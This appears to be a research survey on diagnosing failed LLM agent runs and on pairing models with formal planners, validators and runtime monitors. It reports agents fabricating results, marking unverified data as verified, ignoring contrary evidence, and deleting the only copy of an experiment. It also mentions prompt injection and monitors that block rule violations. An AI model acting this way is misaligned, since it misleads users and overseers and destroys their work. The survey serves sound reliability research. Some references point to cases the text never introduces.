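A common way to diagnose failed runs is to sort them by type. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 types of failure in systems where several agents work together. The list, called MAST, is based on a close reading of 150 logs, and the paper comes with more than 1,600 labeled logs from seven agent frameworks. Problems of system design, such as disobeying the task specification or repeating steps, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as not asking for clarification, made up 32.3%, and poor verification, such as approving a wrong result, made up 23.5%.

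Counts like these help a developer decide what to work on. Cemri and colleagues tested one such decision by changing a system's workflow and rerunning its tasks, and the success rate rose by 9.4%. But the list doesn't suit every design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that several of the failure types, such as losing the conversation history, arise only when agents share one process, and not when each agent keeps its own context.

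A bigger limitation is that a label describes the symptom rather than the cause. Wang and colleagues applied the MAST labels to the 95 failed runs in their study, and 44 were labelled "incorrect verification". The original fault was a fabrication in 16 of the 44 and a wrong decision in another 16. In six, one agent had garbled the task when handing it to the others. The rest began with misread observations or a defective brief. To catch the fabrications, a verifier would have had to check the source of a claim, but to catch the garbled tasks it would have had to compare the task as handed over with what the user asked, so a developer can't tell from the label alone which check to build.

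### Naming the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) pose the more specific problem of identifying which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. In 126 of these runs, an algorithm assembled the team, and the runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team called Magentic-One and are mostly longer, up to 130 steps.

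Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run after a correct action replaces what agent $i$ did at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes qualify, the label goes to the earliest. This definition is good for debugging because it concerns what would happen if somebody fixed the step. But the annotators judged the second condition by reading, without rerunning the teams. The definition also assumes that every action after the corrected one goes right, so even a mistake that the agents later repaired can qualify.

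The three annotators, all experts on agents, spent 84 hours on the 184 runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the agent and step responsible for each failure. It tried reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On the short runs, when GPT-4o didn't have the right answer to the research question, all three methods named the correct step less often than random guessing would (19%).

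Newer models do far better. The table gives accuracy when the model isn't shown the right answer. The last row comes from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), who also ran the test in the second row.

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
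| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

One agent builds an influence graph by dividing the log into segments and linking two segments when the later one reused something from the earlier one that contributed to the failure. Another agent starts from a suspect segment and works backward along the links, moving the blame to an earlier segment only if it can confirm the connection in the original log.

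Bakish and colleagues also tried a much simpler change, using a program to group consecutive steps by the same agent without altering their content. On the short runs, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 19.8% to 45.2%. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, or three runs out of 125, and got slightly worse at naming the agent at fault. The stronger model could apparently work out the grouping for itself, so some of the benefit of structure disappeared as models improved. Opus 5 still gained 11 runs from the full graph.

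*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) describes a method that had the best step accuracy in the paper's own comparison on both groups of runs, so the August figures may no longer be the best. The method was still much less accurate at identifying steps than at identifying agents.

High accuracy at identifying the responsible agent can make a method look better than it is. When *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o test on the Magentic-One runs, the model identified the right agent 59.8% of the time and the right step 6.9% of the time. These runs involve fewer than six agents on average but often dozens of steps, so a judge can easily pick the right agent but the wrong step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares a GPT-4o judge with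 a simple program that scores each step for error messages, retries, repetition and drift from the task. On the Magentic-One runs, both found the right step 17.2% of the time. On the short runs, the judge found it 30.2% of the time and the program 12.7%.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, labels the cause of each failure by experiment instead of judgment. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. Inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own, and if an agent sometimes fails by chance, the inserted error may not have caused the failure. *DeFA* (2026) also notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer for the cause.

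### The study of 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues collected more than a name and a step. For each failed run, they filled in an *episode record*:

$$E = \langle O, I_E, \mathcal{L}, D, C, M, \sigma, U \rangle$$

Here $O$ is the origin of the fault, $I_E$ is the set of requirements it affected, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the chain of links that carried the wrong state from step to step. $D$ lists any detections, $C$ the responses to them, and $M$ the visible failure. The last two entries are the scale of the evaluation and the annotator's uncertainty. Each event also has a phase, such as planning or verifying, and a kind of state, such as the agent's beliefs about the task or the messages between agents. In practice, the record has 38 fields, and any field that refers to a step must include a log location where a reader can check it.

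Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When and seven from the MAST collection. In the Who&When runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults began as wrong decisions made with adequate information, 26% as fabrications, and 11% as observations that the agent misread or dropped. In one fabrication, an agent gave a tool the placeholder `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` and the tool reported success. In ten runs, the manager of a team passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the agents never saw the real question.

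The origin matched the human label for the decisive step in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs. In 37 it was earlier, usually because the plan already contained a false assumption and the labeled step acted on it. In the other 11 it was later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labeled mistake and failed for a different reason. Two careful readings of the same log can thus differ on the cause, so a step accuracy near 100% on Who&When is hard to interpret.

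#### Unused evidence

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in seven of these runs. In 60 (88% of the 68), an agent had the evidence in its input but did not act on it. The agent never mentioned the evidence in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 it acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

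In 29 runs (31%), an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the wrong state and only four removed part of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, often detected that the team was stuck in a loop. It then changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

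The sample contains no successful repairs partly because it includes only failed runs. If a response had completely removed the wrong state, the run would have had a good chance of succeeding and so being excluded. The same is true of runs in which the agent used the evidence instead of ignoring it. These figures describe how runs fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents correct themselves.

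#### A crash outside the model

In the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw the orchestrator ask the model for a progress report, the model provider's content filter reject the request with an error, and the harness then print a final answer that no agent had written. A text search of all 184 Who&When logs found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), and 25 of those 26 ended with such an answer. None of the short runs had this crash.

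Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't explain these answers, because no model produced them. For 21 of the 25 runs, the benchmark's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator, mostly the one that browses the web. Those labels may still be right, since an earlier mistake may already have made failure unavoidable. But a method can score well on this part of the benchmark without detecting the crash, and a developer who relied on its results would work on the web-browsing agent and leave the harness unchanged.

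#### Which controls could have helped

For each run, Wang and colleagues also judged which kinds of control would have observed the fault and been able to act on the affected state. The table leaves out two kinds that met both conditions in fewer than five runs.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 70 | 11 |
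| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Rules on permitted actions | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Protocol for communication between agents | 18 | 4 |

Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored.

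These results are judgments about logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. An independent judge would have had something to find in 74% of runs, but the study did not measure how often a judge would have found it. One instance of the language model Claude annotated each run, and no human checked how reliably it filled in the records. The sample is whichever batches the researchers finished within their budget rather than a random draw, though its Who&When runs match the benchmark in length. Nearly all of the runs are question answering, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study has little bearing on mistakes like the renamed account. The crash figure is the most reliable result because it comes from a text search of every log.

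### Larger samples

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by agents that work through a command line. The runs cover seven models, mostly from 2025, in three harnesses. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people then checked each failed run and set the final labels.

They marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions were about steps 7, 12 and 16, and the median run was 27 steps long. In one run, GPT-5 issued a command to enter a code repository, but the command didn't change the folder it was working in and printed nothing. GPT-5 assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared 21 steps later, when it tried to save its work to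 the repository.

An early error followed by a long stretch with no sign of trouble fits the result from the 95 runs. Lee's comparison of tools would probably have missed the website agent's mistake, because the agent was using ordinary tools in the wrong place.

Because Zhao and colleagues included successful runs, they could also study recovery. About 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent overcame. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Agents in the failed runs may have had less time to respond, since the count stops at the point of no return. Still, the comparison suggests that using the available evidence is part of what separates success from failure, and it supports this better than a sample of failures could.

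#### Catching the error during the run

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch failures as they happen. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the first part of a run and predicted whether it had already passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the doomed runs when it knew just the task's name, and 28.8% when it also knew the task's requirements. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. A written list of requirements helps, as Wang and colleagues judged it would, but the improvement is much smaller than one might expect from their 67%. The monitor also seldom warned in time to prevent the failure.

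Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found similar limits when models read complete runs. Their 2,518 runs cover software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. The best of six frontier models found that exact step in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed command-line runs. When answers within three steps also counted, the best scores rose to about half, which may be good enough for a developer who can read the neighboring steps. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, but the models had opposite biases. On software repair, two in five of the runs that GPT-5.5 flagged as failed were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed two thirds of the failures.

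The judges were weakest on long runs, where people most need help. About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive step to find, because they failed through many weak decisions that added up.

Feedback from the environment seems to help agents greatly in recovering from mistakes. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software repair tasks and 19% of command-line tasks, even though the software agents usually failed to notice their mistake in their own reasoning. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to tests, which catch an error whether or not the agent suspects one. They describe the recovery results as directional because the samples are smaller.

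Their most practical result is Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters that they trained on the labeled runs to judge each step. Using Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%. Using the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose from the same attempts gave 84.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, Scout raised success from 75.6% to 78.0%. However, choosing among finished runs doesn't repair any of them, and it only suits work that an agent can attempt several times without consequences.

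Checking only failed runs also misses some of the damage. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, including some in runs that passed. Three quarters of the 65 were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long experiment and went on to complete its task.

### What to read and what to record

The agent's written reasoning is most useful for finding false premises, which started 30.7% of the failures that Zhao and colleagues examined. In one run, an agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means a program is missing. It wrote that it seemed to lack privileges, and ended up creating a shared folder in the wrong place. The commands alone would have revealed the wrong location, but the written reasoning also shows the mistaken inference behind it. That inference may not be the true cause, but a developer can correct it and rerun the agent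 to check.

Other causes are easier to find in the harness's own records. A log of the current folder after every command would have shown the website agent's error at step 2, without anyone having to interpret prose. In the renamed-account run, a log of changes to outside systems would have contained just the two actions that mattered. A field recording what produced the final answer, with "harness" as a possible value, would have exposed the content-filter crashes, so nobody would have had to find them by chance. Typed fields also remove the need to infer the agent's decision from text, which the parser in the poker study often got wrong.

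Provenance, a record of where each stored fact came from, would help most with fabrications. If every fact had to carry the ID of the tool result that supports it, a program could reject an invented distance because it had no source. The program couldn't reject a distance that the agent had misread from a real page, because it would have a valid ID. A person could still follow the ID to the page and see the mistake.

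In 40 of the 95 runs, the largest group, the failure began when an agent had adequate information and chose badly. These records would not be enough to identify that kind of error. The log can show what the agent knew when it chose, but a person or another model still has to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

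## Passing plans to a formal planner or solver

When an agent has the information it needs but still chooses badly, one option is to leave fewer choices to the model. The model describes the task in a formal language, and an ordinary program works out which actions will complete it and in what order.

The work then splits into four jobs. The model translates the request into a formal problem. A planner or other solver searches for an answer. A validator, usually a much simpler program, checks the answer step by step. The model then reports the result in plain language. Designers can assign these jobs differently, for example by having a language model find the plan and a program only check it.

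### A locked file in PDDL

Most of this work uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a locked report from the inbox to the archive and leave it locked. The first of two PDDL files, the *domain*, describes the possible actions:

```
(define (domain filing)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types file folder)
  (:predicates (in ?f - file ?d - folder)
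               (locked ?f - file)
               (unlocked ?f - file))
  (:action unlock
    :parameters (?f - file)
    :precondition (locked ?f)
    :effect (and (unlocked ?f) (not (locked ?f))))
  (:action lock
    :parameters (?f - file)
    :precondition (unlocked ?f)
    :effect (and (locked ?f) (not (unlocked ?f))))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?f - file ?from - folder ?to - folder)
    :precondition (and (in ?f ?from) (unlocked ?f))
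    :effect (and (in ?f ?to) (not (in ?f ?from)))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are placeholders. The action `move` can run only if the file is in the folder `?from` and is unlocked. Afterwards the file is in `?to` and no longer in `?from`. The second file, the *problem*, lists the objects, the facts at the start and the goal:

```
(define (problem archive-report)
  (:domain filing)
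  (:objects report - file
            inbox archive - folder)
  (:init (in report inbox) (locked report))
  (:goal (and (in report archive) (locked report))))
```

A state $s$ is the set of facts that are currently true. An action $a$ can run in $s$ if all its preconditions are in that set. It then deletes some facts and adds others:

$$s' = \big(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)\big) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

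A planner searches through these states for a path from the start to the goal. Here it finds three steps:

| Step | Must be true before | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `(unlock report)` | report is locked | in inbox, unlocked |
| `(move report inbox archive)` | in inbox, unlocked | in archive, unlocked |
| `(lock report)` | report is unlocked | in archive, locked |

A validator would reject a plan that began with `move`, because `(unlocked report)` isn't true at the start. It would also reject `unlock` followed by `move`, because both actions can run but they leave the report unlocked, which doesn't meet the goal. An agent can use such rejections to revise its plan. The test environment in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a tool that identifies the first wrong action and describes in plain language which rule it broke.

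### What the guarantee covers

If a correct validator accepts a plan, each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and the goal holds at the end. This guarantee applies only to the model described in the two PDDL files. It carries over to the real file system if the real actions behave as the domain describes, the starting facts are true, the goal expresses what the user wanted, and nothing else changes the files in the meantime. The last condition failed in the file-lock experiment, where a background job kept flipping the locks.

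A wrong translation can therefore produce a valid plan for the wrong task. If the model omits `(locked report)` from the goal, the planner returns `unlock` and `move`, the validator accepts them, and a confidential report is left unlocked in the archive. If the model instead omits `(unlocked ?f)` from the preconditions of `move`, a plan with the single step `move` passes the check but fails when run on the real file.

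The same limit applies when the planner finds no plan. If it has explored every reachable state, the formal problem has no solution, but the real task may still have one. If it ran out of time first, even the formal problem may have a solution.

### LLM+P and LLM-Modulo

The 2023 system LLM+P used a language model to translate tasks into input for a classical planner. According to *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote only the problem file, and somebody had to supply the domain file and a matching example in advance. Limiting the model to the problem file removes many opportunities for error, but the approach only works for tasks whose actions somebody has already formalized.

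LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the language model suggest plans and external verifiers check them. According to the summary in *One STEP at a time* (2024), they argued that language models can neither produce fully executable plans by themselves nor verify their own work. The model can be wrong often in this design, because the verifier discards its failures. If each attempt is valid with probability $q$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid plan in $n$ attempts is

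$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

This is pass@k, the right measure here because the validator can pick out the valid plan before the agent acts.

The case for LLM+P rests on formal planners being better at search than language models, so it weakens as language models improve. The case for LLM-Modulo weakens less, because even a language model that plans well may produce plans that need checking.

### Getting the translation right

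Laule and colleagues set a harder translation task than LLM+P did. Their benchmark describes a setting in plain language and gives the names of the actions, the objects, the starting position and the goal. The model has to work out each action's preconditions and effects. In one setting, a robot arm sorts colored rings onto pegs, and the model must infer that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another.

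Their system, PDDLCoder, is an agent that writes the two PDDL files and then improves them for up to 50 turns, using its tools in any order. An editor rejects changes that contain syntax errors. The planner Fast Downward looks for a plan for up to a minute. A second language model reads the plan and the original description, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that make no sense. At the end, a simulator with the correct rules, which PDDLCoder never sees, runs the plan.

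The table gives success rates on 106 problems. Every method used the model DeepSeek v4 Flash and ran once per problem. NL2Plan is an earlier translation system with a fixed sequence of stages.

| Method | Elevator | Hanoi | Ring and Peg | Satellite | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 90% | 75% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 89.6% |
| Chain of thought, no planner | 90% | 60% | 96.7% | 55.6% | 74.5% |
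| NL2Plan | 70% | 40% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 45.3% |

PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems than chain of thought, 14 of them from the Satellite domain. Its advantage seems to be mostly in large problems, since chain of thought solved none with more than 100 objects. PDDLCoder also used far more tokens, about 173,000 input and 33,000 output tokens per problem, compared with 2,500 and 7,400 for chain of thought.

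In two of PDDLCoder's 11 failures, the planner found no plan. In the other nine, it found a plan that solved the formal problem but not the real one. A few of these nine may come from a later step, in which a language model converts the plan to the simulator's format. When Laule and colleagues removed the second model that reads the plan, failures of this kind rose from 9 to 28, and overall success fell to 68.9%, below chain of thought. The planner therefore helped only when a language model also compared its plan with the request, using informal reasoning.

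Results also varied a lot with the translator. PDDLCoder solved 56 problems with gpt-oss-120b but none with Llama 4 Scout, mostly because Llama 4 Scout couldn't produce valid syntax. Saraiva and Kirste also find that writing a whole specification at once as free text is brittle, so they have the model build the problem piece by piece through tool calls.

#### Translating the rules once

Another approach is to translate the rules in advance, so that an expert can correct the translation before anyone relies on it. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) applies this to insurance claims. A large reasoning model translates the terms of a policy once into first-order logic, a formal language with properties, relations and words such as "every" and "some". Each term in the formal version carries the policy's own definition, because a policy might, for instance, exclude cousins from its definition of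 "relative".

When a claim arrives, a smaller model turns it into a set of facts $\phi$, such as who is ill and how that person is related to the policyholder. If $T$ is the formal policy, a theorem prover then tests whether coverage follows:

$$T \cup \phi \models \text{covered}$$

Peer and Stabinger report that, without human corrections, the system is competitive with leading reasoning models. With a corrected policy, it beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 10 percentage points and gives the same result on every run. The prover also lists the rules it used, so an expert who disagrees with a decision can see which rule to fix.

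They also describe the design as immune to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in its input. This is true only of the prover, which can't follow a sentence like "approve this claim". A language model still extracts the facts from the claim, and if it extracts a false one, the prover will derive the wrong decision with a valid proof.

### Language models as planners

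Early language models were so poor at planning that it made sense to leave the search to a planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that this is no longer always true. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The models received each task as PDDL and had one attempt, without tools, while three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The validation program VAL checked the models' plans. They also made a second version of each task by replacing all the meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

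| Model or planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was compared with strong planners. Some Blocksworld tasks, which involve restacking blocks into given towers, had hundreds of blocks, and the models produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps.

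The models and planners did well in different domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Using Gemini for the four domains where it did better and Scorpion Maidu for the other four would have solved 279 tasks, more than either solved alone.

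The planners are still far more efficient. They run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while the models need clusters of graphics processors and use orders of magnitude more energy. The comparison accepted any valid plan, whatever its length, and Corrêa and colleagues note that planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

The study shows that a language model can now find the plan itself, but the study still relied on VAL to check it. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. A model can return an invalid plan that looks valid, whereas a sound planner returns nothing when it fails. The tasks were already written in PDDL, so the results don't measure how well models handle requests in ordinary language.

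#### Planning one step at a time

A model might plan better when it can see the effect of each step. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld problems. In the step-wise version, the model chose one action at a time in a simulator, saw the new state and could start over. In the direct version, it wrote a complete plan, and if a validator rejected it, the model tried again from scratch without being told why. Each method had three minutes per problem.

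Fast Downward solved 87 problems, the step-wise agent 68 and the direct method 65. The step-wise agent's three-problem lead over the direct method comes from a single run and could easily be chance, and the agent used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. It also gave up on six problems that it wrongly judged unsolvable or couldn't solve, and the direct method solved four of them.

Göbel and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave the agent the wrong kind of feedback. A coding agent gets failed tests that point to a mistake, but a new arrangement of blocks doesn't show whether the agent is closer to the goal. The direct method's retries also show that attempts aren't independent, although the simple formula for repeated attempts assumes they are. The method needed a median of two attempts on the problems it solved but failed a median of 15 times on the others before time ran out,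 so there were some problems it couldn't solve by retrying.

#### Unfamiliar domains

Blocksworld is an old puzzle, so models' training data probably contains many solutions to it. On the 49 problems that all the methods solved, Haiku's plans were mostly shorter than those of a planner that uses any remaining time to shorten its plans. Göbel and colleagues take this as a sign of recall from training data. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise describes a model that treated an unordered list of facts about blocks as towers, probably because the puzzle was in its training data.

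The random names in the study by Corrêa and colleagues partly test whether Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on recognizing the domains. In its reasoning, the model often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, but never the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four domains, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

Small models can fail completely outside their training domains. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 planning examples from ten domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains but for none in two unseen domains. Rewarding it for plans that VAL accepted didn't help in those two domains.

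This is probably weak evidence about much larger models. Laule and colleagues created the Ring and Peg domain for their own benchmark, and DeepSeek v4 Flash still solved 29 of its 30 problems with chain of thought alone. A simple new domain evidently doesn't stop such a model, though a complicated one might.

### Checking actions before they run

An agent acting in the world often commits to one step before it has worked out the rest. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance. They gave models 50 tasks in ordinary language and used a hidden PDDL version of each to determine which actions were possible. The model wrote a complete plan in the offline setting. In the online setting, an agent called tools to inspect or change the state, and a single impossible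 action ended the run.

Every model did worse acting online than planning offline, though acting online should be no harder, because an agent can read the whole task, make a complete plan and then carry it out. GPT-4o had the best result on solvable tasks in both settings, with 77.5% offline and 40.0% online. Agents looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two thirds of their runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

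Having the same model review each action as a critic barely changed this (66% of runs, compared with 67% without it). The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't look at the state either. The models also rarely recognized impossible tasks, identifying them in only 32 of 360 attempts. GPT-4o and the other three models are old and not trained to reason at length, so current models would presumably score higher. But the critic's failure shows that the choice of checker matters. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator that catches impossible actions before they run, though they didn't test whether the agents would then recover.

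#### Writing only possible actions

A program can keep the model from writing impossible actions, instead of catching them afterward. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works this way on simulated household tasks. A vision-language model first explores the rooms and records where the relevant objects are. A language model then plans from these facts, while a PDDL description of the household determines which actions are possible in each state.

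The restriction applies to every token. If $u$ is the part of an action that the model has written and $s$ is the current state, the probability of the next token $v$ becomes

$$p_C(v \mid s,u) \;\propto\; p(v \mid u)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,uv \text{ begins an action that is possible in } s\,\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the locked-file example, the only possible first action is `unlock`, so the model couldn't write `move`. But it could then lock and unlock the file forever without breaking a rule. The agent therefore also runs a tree search, which tries many continuations and scores them by how close they come to the goal.

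The table gives success rates for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in two simulators. All five versions planned from the same recorded facts.

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Neither restriction nor search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Long reasoning | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Possible actions only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In ALFWorld, where plans are longer, the restriction and the search each solved less than a third of the tasks when used alone, but together they solved nearly all. Even a 4-billion-parameter version of the full agent (94.5% and 90.3%) beat Gemini 3 Flash choosing actions directly from images (91.0% and 50.8%).

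The comparison favors the structured agent in one respect, because the language model never had to translate a request. The agent had a formal model of the household, and a fixed program derived its goal from the benchmark's symbolic annotations. The remaining failures mostly occurred before planning, when the agent missed an object such as a fork that blended into a tabletop. Every plan was executable according to the recorded facts, but it could still fail if those facts were wrong.

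#### Checking single steps of reasoning

A program can also check a chain of thought one claim at a time. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles, such as working out who owns which pet. The model makes one claim per turn, such as "Alice has the cat". A program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities, rejects any claim that contradicts the grid and fills in whatever follows from the claims it accepts. A second version also gives the model a hint after each step, pointing to the open question with the fewest possible answers.

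On 14 puzzles with Claude Haiku, SymStep solved 12, or all 14 with hints. Plain chain of thought solved none, and neither did Logic-LM, in which the model translates the whole puzzle into code for a solver.

The zeros are hard to trust. Chain of thought also failed on all 35 puzzles from a published benchmark, including some with only two houses. When Usmanova and colleagues ran the larger Claude Sonnet, its baselines also scored zero, but this was because the scoring program couldn't read its wordier answers, and a similar fault may have lowered Haiku's scores. SymStep avoids this problem because its answers come from the grid. On 15 problems from a law school admission test, where chain of thought clearly produced readable answers, it solved 13 and SymStep solved all 15.

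Comparing versions of SymStep is more informative. On six puzzles, over three runs, the version with hints but no error messages solved everything, while the version with error messages but no hints solved 72%. When the second version failed, the model had gone in circles rather than contradicted itself. The program was apparently more useful for keeping track of possibilities than for catching mistakes.

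SymStep's check is also weaker than a proof, because it tests only whether a claim is consistent with the grid, so a claim can pass without following from the clues. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have a different pet (a cat, a dog or a fish), and the only clue so far is that Alice doesn't have the dog. The claim that she has the cat passes, even though she might have the fish.

#### Verifying a plan and enforcing its rules

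He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use formal checks both before and during a run. They start from a written policy, such as an airline's rules for cancellations. A language model drafts formal versions of the rules, and people correct them. One rule requires that before any cancellation $c$, the agent has made a call $c'$ that confirmed that no flight on the same reservation has departed:

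$$\forall c\in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c'\in \text{NoneFlown}:\; c' \prec c \,\wedge\, \mathrm{id}(c')=\mathrm{id}(c) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{result}(c')=\text{true}$$

Here $\prec$ means "comes before". For each request, the model writes a plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. The verification program Dafny tries to prove that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules. If the proof fails, the model receives the reason and revises the plan, up to eight times. During the run, a monitor checks each proposed call against the rules and blocks violations. The agent may depart from the plan and can return to it when the monitor blocks a call.

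Checking the plan in advance catches some problems that blocking individual calls can't. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. An agent breaks this rule by stopping too soon, so there is no offending call to block. Dafny can reject a plan if any path to success omits the read.

He et al. tested four models on 207 tasks covering airline and retail customer service, plus file and document work from Toolathlon. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

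| | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, no safeguards | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Completed without a violation, no safeguards | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed without a violation, Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Cost per task, no safeguards | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task, Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

On the customer-service tasks, Soteria greatly raised the success rate but roughly doubled the cost, because it makes a new plan after each customer message. On Toolathlon, it was cheaper but completed fewer tasks overall. More than half of the tasks that the unguarded agent completed involved a rule violation, so whether Soteria's result is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter.

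With Soteria, none of the four models broke a rule on any task. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the monitor and the score used the same formal rules, so a mistake in those rules would affect both. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some rules and added missing ones. Writing and checking the 24 to 41 rules for each benchmark took a few hours.

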